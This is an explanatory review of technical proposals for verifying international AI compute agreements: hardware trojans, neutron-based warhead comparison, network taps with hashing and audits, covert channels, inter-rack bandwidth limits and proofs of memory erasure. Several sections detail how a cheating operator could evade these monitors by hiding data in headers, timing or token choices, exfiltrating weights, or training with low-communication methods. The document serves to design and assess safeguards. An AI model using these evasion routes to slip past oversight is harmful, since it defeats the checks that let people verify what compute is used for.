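A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could create one by altering only the dopants, the impurities that give each region of silicon its electrical properties. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged. In one example, a random number generator still passed its tests, but anyone who knew about the change could predict its output. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues detected dopant changes with an electron microscope in 2014, so Cankaya slightly overstates the difficulty in calling such trojans nearly impossible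 to detect even with one. But Sugawara's team had to strip away most of the chip's layers first, so inspectors could use the technique on samples but not on the chips they would rely on.

States could also interfere during design, packaging or shipping. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could influence the enclosure's design to leave it open to a particular kind of laser attack. Even simple devices carry some of this risk. Cankaya points out that a receiver for optical signals contains a sophisticated processor, and that a country needs years and expensive facilities to secure the supply of such parts for its own use.

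Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the measurements needed also reveal secrets about its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and displays only a green or red light. The host country worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it will show green for a fake. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have produced no electronics that both sides trust, except extremely minimal chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

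Researchers at Princeton built one information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Its age makes sabotage less likely, because nobody making chips in the 1970s had a reason to target a future warhead inspection. A guarantee processor would be far more complex. Petrie and Aarne say it would ideally match one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell chip, though they say less could work. Dividing Blackwell's 208 billion transistors by 192 gives about a billion per unit.

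### Comparing warheads without revealing them

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a warhead test that avoids trusted electronics. The inspector chooses a reference warhead that is very likely to be genuine, such as one from a deployed missile, and checks whether another warhead is identical to it. Neutrons pass through each warhead into detectors that count how many arrive at each point. These counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with a number that brings the expected count up to an agreed total.

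Suppose the agreed total is 5,000, and a genuine warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through at one point. The host preloads that detector with 3,800. After the test it shows about 5,000, the total the inspector already knew. If a fake lets 1,500 neutrons through, the detector shows about 5,300. The count normally varies by about √5,000, or 71, so a difference of 300 stands out.

A dishonest host could preload the fake warhead's detectors with a count of only 3,500. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors to use with each warhead. Half the time, the false set ends up behind the reference warhead and shows about 4,700, which exposes the cheating. Each repetition halves the host's chance of escaping detection, so after ten tests it is about one in 1,000. The proposed detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel and contain no circuits. In 2016, Glaser, Goldston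 and two colleagues demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

The test works because it only checks whether two objects are the same. A data centre's work, however, changes constantly and has no physical reference object to be compared with. Still, the test shows that the two sides can sometimes avoid giving a secret to a device they both have to trust. Cankaya's own design for AI data centres is meant to do this by having each side check the other's devices.

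### The case for a shared design

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that existing commercial designs often wouldn't be secure enough. They suggest using an open design, such as the OpenTitan security chip, and having experts from both sides demand a reason for every design choice. Publication alone wouldn't be enough because, as they note, people have suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two published encryption standards.

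Alternatively, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a trojan in only one processor would not be enough to cheat. The two sides would still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. This is the strongest reply to the objection, because a comparison circuit can be far simpler than a processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the components might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

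To catch trojans added during manufacture, inspectors would monitor the factories and thoroughly test about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Testing one in 200 would raise it to 99%. Altering thousands of chips for a secret training run would therefore be risky. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a model may take only one compromised device, and a sample of one in 1,000 would miss it 99.9% of the time. The inspectors must also be able to recognise a trojan in the devices they test.

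Petrie and Aarne argue that security doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made violations less attractive without perfect verification. The precedent is not reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while party to the treaty.

### A remote off switch

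Owners may reject a chip that can restrict them even if they trust its design. Whoever renews a chip's licence can switch the chip off by refusing. Ansari expects many states to object to giving this power to a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States. China has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, and Bill Foster's plan to require licences for advanced GPUs would add to that suspicion.

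Chips with built-in government access have met opposition before. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, privacy concerns and technical weaknesses prevented its wide adoption.

Petrie and colleagues reply that a system that only records gives states no new coercive power, and that a restricting system could require several states to approve any rule. But even with shared control, if chips stop working unless k out of n states sign each update, any n − k + 1 states can shut them down by refusing to sign. With five states and four required signatures, any two states could shut down every chip, although imposing a new rule would take four. If only three signatures were required, a shutdown would take three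 refusals, but three states could also impose rules on the other two.

Petrie and Aarne suggest guaranteeing a minimum level of use that no later update could take away. This would prevent a complete shutdown, but if the guaranteed mode had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

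## Network taps that commit to data centre traffic

A verifier that can't trust a processor sealed in beside the AI chips can instead record traffic on the data centre's cables. If network taps hash everything that enters and leaves the data centre, the prover must later account for all of it, including traffic from jobs missing from its log. Taps are therefore one of the few methods that help with coverage.

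*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for this purpose, the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya's working draft for MIRI adds the rest of a verification system for an agreement between rival states. Neither design has been built, and Cankaya invites readers to point out mistakes in the draft.

### External and internal links

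External links connect a data centre to the outside world and carry prompts, answers, files and engineers' commands. Internal links connect the chips to each other and to storage. Network engineers call the external traffic north-south and the internal traffic east-west.

External traffic is light compared with the traffic between GPUs. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the external traffic of a unit of 256 H100s that produces 385,000 tokens a second. Chat services often send each token in its own package of about 250 bytes, so the output comes to 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second. A cheap 10-gigabit network card could monitor that. A single H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs, more than 9,000 times the external traffic of the whole unit.

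The gateway therefore covers only the external links. Covering these is enough in principle, because a prover has to send instructions to its chips and get results back. But the gateway can only make it hard to get a hidden job's results out, not stop the job from running.

Taps on internal links could provide more direct evidence. According to Cankaya's note, it is feasible to hash all traffic to and from storage, but only random samples of traffic between chips. Many chips communicate over short copper cables, which are harder to split than optical fibre. Tapping copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Some groups of Google's TPUs contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run could fit inside one group, where taps between groups would miss it.

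### Recording a request

Suppose a customer's question to a chatbot reaches the data centre encrypted. A server at the edge decrypts it and passes it to the gateway, which replaces parts of each packet's header (the addressing information in front of the content) and forwards the packet to the GPUs. The answer leaves by the same route.

The gateway also hashes packet contents in groups of a fixed size. It has no information about where a question begins or ends, or whether a packet holds part of an answer, a file or an engineer's login session. If each group has 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token answer, the first hash would cover all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens would go into the next hash.

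The prover stores the contents and keeps an index of which answers went into which hash. It can also give the verifier a version of the index with only general labels, such as "chat answer" or "file download", so the verifier can choose what to check. The verifier doesn't have to trust the labels, because the audit tests them.

Only the hashes leave the site. They travel to the verifier over a single fibre. The prover receives an identical copy and recomputes each hash from its own records to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides store the hashes and record when they arrived. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because someone could hide data in their last digits.

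The size of the groups is a compromise between how many hashes the verifier must store and how much work it must recompute to check one. With one hash per packet, the verifier could check a few tokens at a time but would have to store an enormous number of hashes. One hash a month would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean recomputing a month of work.

Hashing very small groups of packets would also let the verifier recover customers' conversations. If each hash covered one token in a standard package, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. A chip as fast as the best Bitcoin miners could try 5.2 × 10^20 combinations in a month, which is half of all plausible seven-token sequences if each token has about 1,000 plausible successors. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens per package. Hashing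 100 packets together would also prevent this.

The prover's archive would be large but affordable. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second and sending each token in its own 200-byte packet, sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard disks for that much data would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need 200 petabytes a year to store one hash per packet, or 2 petabytes to store one per 100 packets. The prover's archive would be much smaller if it stored only the tokens and rebuilt the packets later.

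### The audit

At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the stored hashes at random and ask the prover to explain them. In Cankaya's draft, the audit takes place in an isolated facility inside the prover's own data centre:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes into the facility over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching packet contents, the index entries, and the weights and settings needed for an exact rerun.
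3. Computers in the facility hash the contents and compare the results with the stored hashes.
4. They run the model on the customer's question and compare the answer with the one in the packets.
5. They check whether the model is on an approved list and whether the agreement allows this use of it. An AI system may have to read the conversation to judge the use.
6. They compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

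If everything is in order, the result can be just the list of hashes the verifier asked about. Otherwise, it identifies the hashes of the suspicious data. The conversation and the weights never leave the data centre. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate future checks as well as current ones.

A prover fails an audit outright if it can't produce contents that match a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the job, or something may have broken. If the facility's computers disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the facility and an investigation begins.

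Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility. At the speed measured for zkLLM, 100 out of 200,000 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests were false. But zkLLM proves a whole-number version of the model, and that version's answers sometimes differ from those the tap hashed. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a backup plan until they can reproduce a GPU's rounding.

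### Avoiding a shared chip

The only parts both sides have to trust are simple physical ones. The most important is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one continues into both. It contains no circuits, so either side can inspect it under a microscope. If a thorough inspection would destroy a splitter, technicians can swap in a new one and take the old one to a laboratory.

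One-way links use a component that lets light through in only one direction. As a further safeguard, the sending device has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving device has no laser. The prover can attach splitters to the link and check that no light comes back.

Every digital device belongs to one side, and the other side checks its output. The verifier relies on the tap's hashing chip, and the prover checks it by recomputing the hashes. The chip could still hide a message in the timing of correct hashes or in small changes to the light, so the prover converts the hashes to electrical signals and sends them out again as fresh light, at times the chip doesn't control. The prover's device could alter the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's chip, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

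The auditing facility uses the same principle on a larger scale. It contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers and run different software. Splitters give all three the same inputs, and the facility releases a verdict only if their outputs match. A saboteur would have to compromise every cluster so that all of them produced the same wrong verdict.

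Modern GPUs are hard to secure, even for a single party. Each cluster therefore uses an untrusted GPU for the heavy calculation and a small, simple computer to compare the result with the prover's claimed answer. The GPU never receives the claimed answer, so a sabotaged GPU can't copy it.

This arrangement plausibly settles who should own a recomputation server, but the prover must let a rival's computers handle its weights and its customers' conversations, where leaking a few bits could matter. A computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, because the missing verdict is a signal. The two sides would therefore have to agree on a limit on such faults. The facility may need only three server racks, so the prover can guard it much more strictly than the rest of the site.

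The whole data centre still needs guards, cameras and regular inspections to stop the prover from bypassing the tap. The prover could also send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya recommends filters and jamming signals to limit these leaks, and thinks keeping them below a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

### Cleaning headers and timing

The gateway hashes only the contents of packets, because companies rarely keep the headers. A prover could therefore hide data in the headers without the audit finding it. For example, a server that opens a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, so each choice can encode nearly 15 bits. A thousand such connections a second could carry about 160 megabytes a day.

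To prevent this, the gateway gives each connection a new port number and keeps a table so it can direct replies correctly. It can fill unused space with zeros, but some header fields must stay unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them could hijack the connection. These fields need random numbers, and whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them.

Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a digital coin flip. Each side's device commits to a number, and then both devices reveal their numbers. The gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one side chose 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chose at random. Both sides can use splitters to check that the gateway put the right numbers in the headers.

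The timing of packets can also carry a message, so the gateway holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Some channels remain, and the paper estimates their worst-case capacity:

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10 ms interval, on one 100-gigabit link | About 1,900 bits a second | Fix the number for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures in a 200,000-GPU cluster | About 1,000 bits a day | Watch for unusual failure rates, or add fake failures |
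| Choice of tokens in the same cluster's answers | 40 million bits a second | Recompute answers exactly |

The first estimate is based on the capacity of the link, which can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 ms. The number of packets sent in each 10 ms interval can encode about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000), 100 times a second. The order of packets from different connections could encode far more, so the gateway also puts them in a fixed order. The prover can then send hidden data through timing only by choosing when to open and close connections.

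The choice of tokens is the most serious problem. Cankaya and colleagues assume that about 0.1 bits per token can escape a check that tolerates rounding differences. The cluster produces 400 million tokens a second, so it could leak a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. Without a check, this would take about 20 minutes. The tolerant check slows the leak more than a hundredfold, but that isn't enough for a cluster this large.

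With exact recomputation, the leak could be much smaller. In a research note on taps, Cankaya roughly estimates it at 100 bits a second for constrained external links, 400,000 times less than the paper's worst case. Cankaya considers testing this estimate on real traffic the most important step in deciding whether external taps are enough.

A leak of even 100 bits a second may be too much for some agreements. At that rate, a hidden research project could send out a page of findings, about 24,000 bits, in four minutes. The design puts no limit on hidden data coming in, so the project's instructions could enter disguised as ordinary prompts or images. The verifier therefore also needs to know whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

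### Costs and existing uses

By Cankaya's estimate, the chat traffic of a 200,000-GPU data centre comes to about 600 gigabits a second at its edge. The cost calculation allows for 100 times as much:

| Part | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing chips | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Optical transceivers | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| Total | | | $885,000 |

This is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost, but it covers only the materials for the taps. The archive, the auditing facility and the guards would cost extra. Internal taps on storage traffic would add an estimated 0.3–0.5% to the data centre's total cost, and internal taps on traffic between chips would add an estimated 0.2–1.5%.

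The processing chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. This makes sabotage at the factory harder, because the saboteur doesn't know what circuit the chip will contain. Hashing 400 gigabits a second would use roughly an eighth of a mid-range FPGA.

Similar taps are already in commercial use, at speeds of 10 to 400 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 FPGA devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly because European rules require records that regulators can rely on. In telecommunications, about 100 US providers use a probe made by Subsentio for lawful interception, the wiretapping that courts and police can order. These examples show that the hardware can copy traffic reliably and keep up with fast links, but they offer little evidence on whether a tap can withstand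 two hostile governments, each of which suspects the other of tampering with it.

The gateway also has to be more reliable than an ordinary tap because all traffic passes through it. If it fails, the servers behind it lose their connection. For the 256-GPU unit, an outage would interrupt revenue of about $67,000 a day at $2 per million tokens.

### Pilots and test results

Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handles about 39 megabits a second, which is 2,500 times too slow for a 100-gigabit link. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable network switch to build NetWarden, a much faster device for cleaning packet headers and timing. But NetWarden's user has to trust the switch, and nobody has yet built such a device with its logic fixed in an FPGA. Cankaya and colleagues expect a first demonstration to need one AI server,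 one gateway and one verification server, and to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It is also working on packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and memory wipes. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification methods. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. Amodo's article describes both projects but gives no results.

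Amodo has also graded the engineering work that this approach needs. It did so for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates parts of the system in software, summarises Amodo's report. According to the summary, Amodo graded 17 workstreams: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These numbers add up to 18, so at least one must be wrong. The summary gives these individual grades:

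| Grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for outputs that can't be reproduced exactly |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation server; devices that remove hidden channels; reporting of results |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

Most of the active work is on comparing outputs, for which methods such as DiFR already existed. Work on securing the recomputation server and removing hidden channels is behind schedule, although the design needs both. The low cost of the parts is therefore a poor guide to how soon a working system could be ready.

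### Undeclared sites and distributed training

Network taps cannot reveal undeclared data centres, and Cankaya and colleagues leave these out of their design. In a summary of *Plan A*, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% could still matter. If the world had ten million H100s and one country secretly gathered 1% of them, those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% of full speed.

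At known sites, training is also harder to monitor than inference. For inference, the verifier can put a gateway around each group of a few hundred chips, because each group contains everything that runs the model. A large training run uses many such groups at once, so the verifier must either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the fast links inside it.

If the training run is spread over several data centres, the external links carry training updates as well as chat traffic. At two bytes per parameter, a full update for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes. Sending it would take about 27 seconds at 600 gigabits a second, but only 0.3 seconds if the links and taps had the hundredfold spare capacity in the cost estimate. Checking the updates is a bigger problem than capacity, because the auditing facility would have to reproduce them exactly, using data from several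 sites, and training is harder to repeat bit for bit than inference.

An agreement could ban training across sites, but companies would still need to move finished models from the data centre that trained them to others that serve customers. The auditing facility could tell an approved transfer from a training update by comparing the file with a checkpoint that the prover had committed to earlier. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration that covers only inference.

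### Traffic that nobody can reproduce

A data centre also sends out login sessions, diagnostics and temperature readings. The prover can store these and show that they match the hashes. But the auditing facility can't recompute an engineer's typing or last month's temperature, so a few extra digits in every reading could carry hidden data. The agreement would have to limit how much of this traffic may leave, and the verifier could check the limit from the stored records. Nobody has published a good breakdown of a real AI data centre's external traffic, so it is unclear how strict the limit could be.

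Ordinary operating systems don't always divide the same data into packets in the same way, so even reproducible data can yield different packets. A prover that doesn't want to store all its traffic therefore needs special network software that divides data consistently. Cankaya reports that such software has produced identical packets across several machines, in research that was unpublished when the draft appeared.

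Some data centres also encrypt traffic between their own servers. The gateway then hashes the encrypted version, and the prover has to store the keys so that the auditing facility can read it later. If the prover can choose the keys freely, it can hide data in that choice too, although a coin flip could prevent this. Confidential computing makes auditing harder still, because if the keys exist only inside protected hardware, even the data centre's operator can't decrypt the traffic. An agreement that used both attestation and network taps would need a secure way to release those keys.

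### Telling a fault from cheating

When an answer doesn't match its hash or its rerun, the verifier can't tell from the mismatch whether the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the auditing software was wrong. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A prover that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has little reason to fear an audit, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning about escalating on ambiguous evidence.

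The rate of mismatches can help the verifier distinguish falsified records from faults, but only if the prover falsifies enough of them. Suppose a 200,000-GPU data centre handles 17 billion requests a day, the verifier checks 3,200 of them, and one honest record in 100,000 fails because of a fault. The verifier would see about one failure a month from faults alone. If the prover falsified 0.1% of its records, the verifier would see about three failures a day, too many to blame on faults. But if the prover falsified 0.001%, or 170,000 requests a day, the rate would rise only to about two failures a month, and the prover could plausibly blame faulty hardware for a long time.

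Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what accidental faults look like. The two sides would also agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses progressively more information until investigators can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. In the draft, Cankaya doesn't specify the steps and asks what inspectors of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could contribute. Repeating an audit can rule out a temporary fault in the facility's own computers, but it can't show whether one of the prover's GPUs made a single random error months earlier, because the error won't recur when the facility reruns the job.

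## Bandwidth limits and memory wipes to rule out hidden training

A verifier can repeat a chatbot's answer much more easily than a training run spread over thousands of chips. One approach therefore forbids training on the monitored chips and checks only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this inference-only verification. The checks must show that the chips run permitted models and do nothing else.

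The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also called Plan A, would begin this way and add verified training later. In this scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The tools for such an agreement aren't ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the LessWrong user David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could be switched back on to serve customers.

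Inference-only verification can leave training possible, as long as it makes training very slow. At the optimistic end of Plan A's estimates, 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring. A cheat could train on those hidden chips at a thousandth of the speed that all the world's chips would allow, so slowing training on monitored chips by more than a thousandfold gains little. If 1% of compute is hidden, slowing it by more than a hundredfold gains little.

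### Limiting the traffic between racks

A rack is a cabinet of servers, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. Racks that train a model together exchange huge updates at every step, while racks that serve a model mostly receive and send text. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and limit the traffic on the slower one that remains.

A group of chips needs far more bandwidth to train a model than to serve it to customers. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients from one training step take up 1.34 TB. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every ten seconds needs about 270 GB/s. When the same model serves customers, 72 GPUs that each produce 10,000 tokens a second send only 1.4 MB/s, at two bytes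 per token.

A limit of 10 MB/s per rack would leave room for that. But an update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds to send, or about 28 hours. Ordinary training sends an update at every step, so a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 30 years.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model sent about 1 GB/s between the servers, and text inference sent about 10 kB/s. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 MB/s, with bursts of 700 kB/s. Video generation caused less traffic because each video took longer to compute. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need a separate, supervised way to load approved weights.

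A limiter only has to count bytes, so the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. The prototype ran as software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A real limiter would have to be a separate device that the operator can't bypass, guarded and inspected like a network tap.

### Training that communicates less

The 30-year figure assumes that racks share an update after every step, but they don't have to. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then average their changes and continue from the result.

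When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained their Llama model this way, sharing changes every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their monitor still flagged the run because the changes crossed the network in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s. They did not test a run designed to stay under the limit, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a determined prover.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, gives a better idea of what is possible. Its developers used a related method, SparseLoCo, which compressed the changes 146-fold and sent them every 30 steps. Suppose the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model:

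- At four bytes per parameter, the uncompressed changes take up 4 TB. Compressed 146-fold, they take up 27 GB.
- At 10 MB/s, sending 27 GB takes 46 minutes.
- If a step takes ten seconds, 30 steps take five minutes.

Each five minutes of training would therefore need about 51 minutes, a tenfold slowdown. That is far from the thousandfold target.

The result depends heavily on the bandwidth limit, and proposed limits differ more than a thousandfold. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 kB/s per rack. It starts from Google's traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which comes to about 20 kB/s for a rack of 100. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* allows 125 MB/s, enough for a rack running at full speed on image-heavy prompts. The table applies the Covenant figures to each limit.

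| Limit | Proposed in | Time to send a full trillion-parameter update | Slowdown with Covenant's compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kB/s | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 116 days | About 900-fold |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 12 days | About 90-fold |
| 10 MB/s | The example above | 28 hours | About 10-fold |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours | Less than 2-fold |

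There are good reasons to doubt that Covenant's method would work so well at the frontier. Its developers trained 20 copies of the model in parallel, but a frontier data centre would need thousands. The finished model is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, and nobody has compared it with an identical model trained in the normal way. The calculation also leaves out the combined changes that a rack has to receive from all the others, which are at least as much data as the changes it sends.

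But low-communication training algorithms are improving, and an agreement that banned ordinary training would give cheats a strong reason to improve them further. The same methods could also undermine rules that apply only to large data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and still train frontier models.

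The lowest bandwidth limits are the safest, but they restrict which services a data centre can sell. At 100 kB/s, a rack could hardly serve image models. An AI agent that operates a computer from a stream of screenshots needs a lot of incoming data, and an operator could use the same bandwidth to bring in new weights.

### Models that do not fit in a rack

Lucid Computing sets a high limit because its design also relies on memory. The operator divides the data centre into racks just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, and a router sends each customer's request to a randomly chosen rack.

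Training needs much more memory than inference, because the chips must also hold gradients and the optimizer state. Lucid Computing assumes that training takes eight bytes per parameter. A model with 60 trillion parameters, which it takes to be ten times the size of current frontier models, would need 480 TB. One rack has 13.5 TB of GPU memory, so training would have to spread a single copy of the model over 36 racks. Intermediate results would have to travel from rack to rack for every token, through a router that picks the destination at random. Lucid Computing estimates that this would slow training at least 350-fold, and more likely 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

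Nobody has built or attacked this design, and an AI research tool produced the estimates. The estimates also depend on who assigns racks to routers. If the operator does, the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold, so Lucid Computing wants auditors to reassign the racks at random.

The design offers little protection against hidden training of smaller models. At eight bytes per parameter, a developer could train a model with up to 1.7 trillion parameters inside one rack, where neither the bandwidth limit nor the router would affect it. The developer could then combine copies from several racks, as Covenant's developers did, and the last row of the table suggests that the limit would hardly slow this down. Lucid Computing says that its bounds cover only pre-training of models larger than the racks are meant to serve.

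Operators would also have to rebuild part of their service, because a rack could only accept requests and return answers. An agent's web searches and code would have to run on other machines.

### Why memory matters

Some data will leak past the verifier's checks on what leaves a rack, so what the rack holds in memory matters. An operator could let small amounts of leaked data accumulate inside a rack over time until they made up a new model. Regular memory wipes would prevent this. After each wipe, the rack would load an approved model over a fast link reserved for that purpose.

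With a limit of 10 MB/s and a wipe every day, at most 864 GB could enter a rack between wipes, which is less than one full update for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Covenant's compression would help less here than it does during training. A compressed update covers only the largest changes from the last few steps, but a whole training run changes nearly all the weights. A rack just reset to the approved model needs all of those changes before it can rejoin the run. Combining wipes with bandwidth limits is therefore much more effective than using either alone, and neither requires the operator to reveal its weights or its customers' data.

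### Proving that memory holds nothing else

A proof of secure erasure requires a machine to fill its memory with data that the verifier knows, which leaves no room for anything else. The verifier needs this proof because a machine could falsely report that it had erased itself. The verifier could send random data over the network, but Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a rack has about 500 TB to fill, including disks. An ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours to send that much data.

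Amodo's engineers instead had the machine generate the data itself, using a protocol by Bursuc and colleagues. This creates a new problem. A machine that can generate the data from a short seed could keep only the seed, use the rest of its memory for something else, and regenerate whatever the verifier asks for. The protocol prevents this by making regeneration too slow:

1. The verifier sends a random seed. Both sides use the same graph, a set of numbered points joined by one-way arrows.
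2. The machine gives every point a label, usually 32 bytes long. To get it, the machine hashes the point's number together with the labels of all the points whose arrows lead to it: L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)).
3. It discards the labels that would be easy to recompute and fills its memory with the others.
4. The verifier asks for the labels at randomly chosen locations and sets a time limit for each reply.
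5. The verifier compares the replies with labels it has computed itself.

Suppose arrows lead from points 4 and 7 to point 9. A machine that has deleted label 9 needs labels 4 and 7 to restore it. If it has deleted those as well, it must first recompute them from earlier labels. The graph's design guarantees that restoring any label the machine is supposed to keep takes a minimum number of hashes.

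The proof works if a cheat can't compute that many hashes before the time limit. Amodo Design assumes a round trip of one millisecond, which is generous for a data centre network. The server's main processor can compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond. The construction requires a power of two, so Amodo chose a graph in which each label takes at least 65,536 hashes to restore, the next power of two above 40,900. A cheat would need at least 1.6 milliseconds and would miss the deadline.

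That margin is narrow, since a hidden processor that computed hashes twice as fast could answer in time. But raising the minimum from 2^16 hashes to 2^20 would give 16 times the protection for only about 56% more work, because the amount of hashing per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size. Amodo's engineers also chose one hash function that runs well on GPUs and another that runs well on main processors, so that a cheater would gain little by using one chip to help the other.

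The sampling formula for job logs also applies here. A hidden 1 GB model would occupy about 0.005% of the GPU memory in a rack of 100 B100s. The verifier needs about 92,000 random requests to have a 99% chance of detecting it. At one millisecond each, these take a minute and a half. Computing the correct answers takes longer, but the verifier can do that beforehand. All the machines must be full at the same time, or the operator could move its data from one to another ahead of the wipe.

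### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

The method is slow because it discards most of the labels it computes. To fill 130 GiB of memory from a single graph, a machine has to compute 9.1 trillion labels and keep only 4.4 billion. At the speed Amodo Design measured, this would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many small graphs reduces the number of discarded labels and lets the processor work on the graphs in parallel. Amodo ran this version on a server with H200s. Scaling up the results, it estimates that wiping all the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in an NVL72 rack, would take 43 minutes.

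Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's test disk was advertised to write at 4,000 MB/s, but its speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB. Filling the full terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB/s. A tray with 15 TB of disks could take more than 24 hours, unless the machine can write to several disks at once.

A 43-minute daily wipe would take up 3% of a tray's working time, which an operator might accept, but a 24-hour wipe would leave no time for customers. Moving the disks from the racks to separate machines would solve this and make it practical again to send random data over the network. Lucid Computing puts the fast memory of a whole rack at 30.5 TB, which a single 400-gigabit link could fill in about ten minutes.

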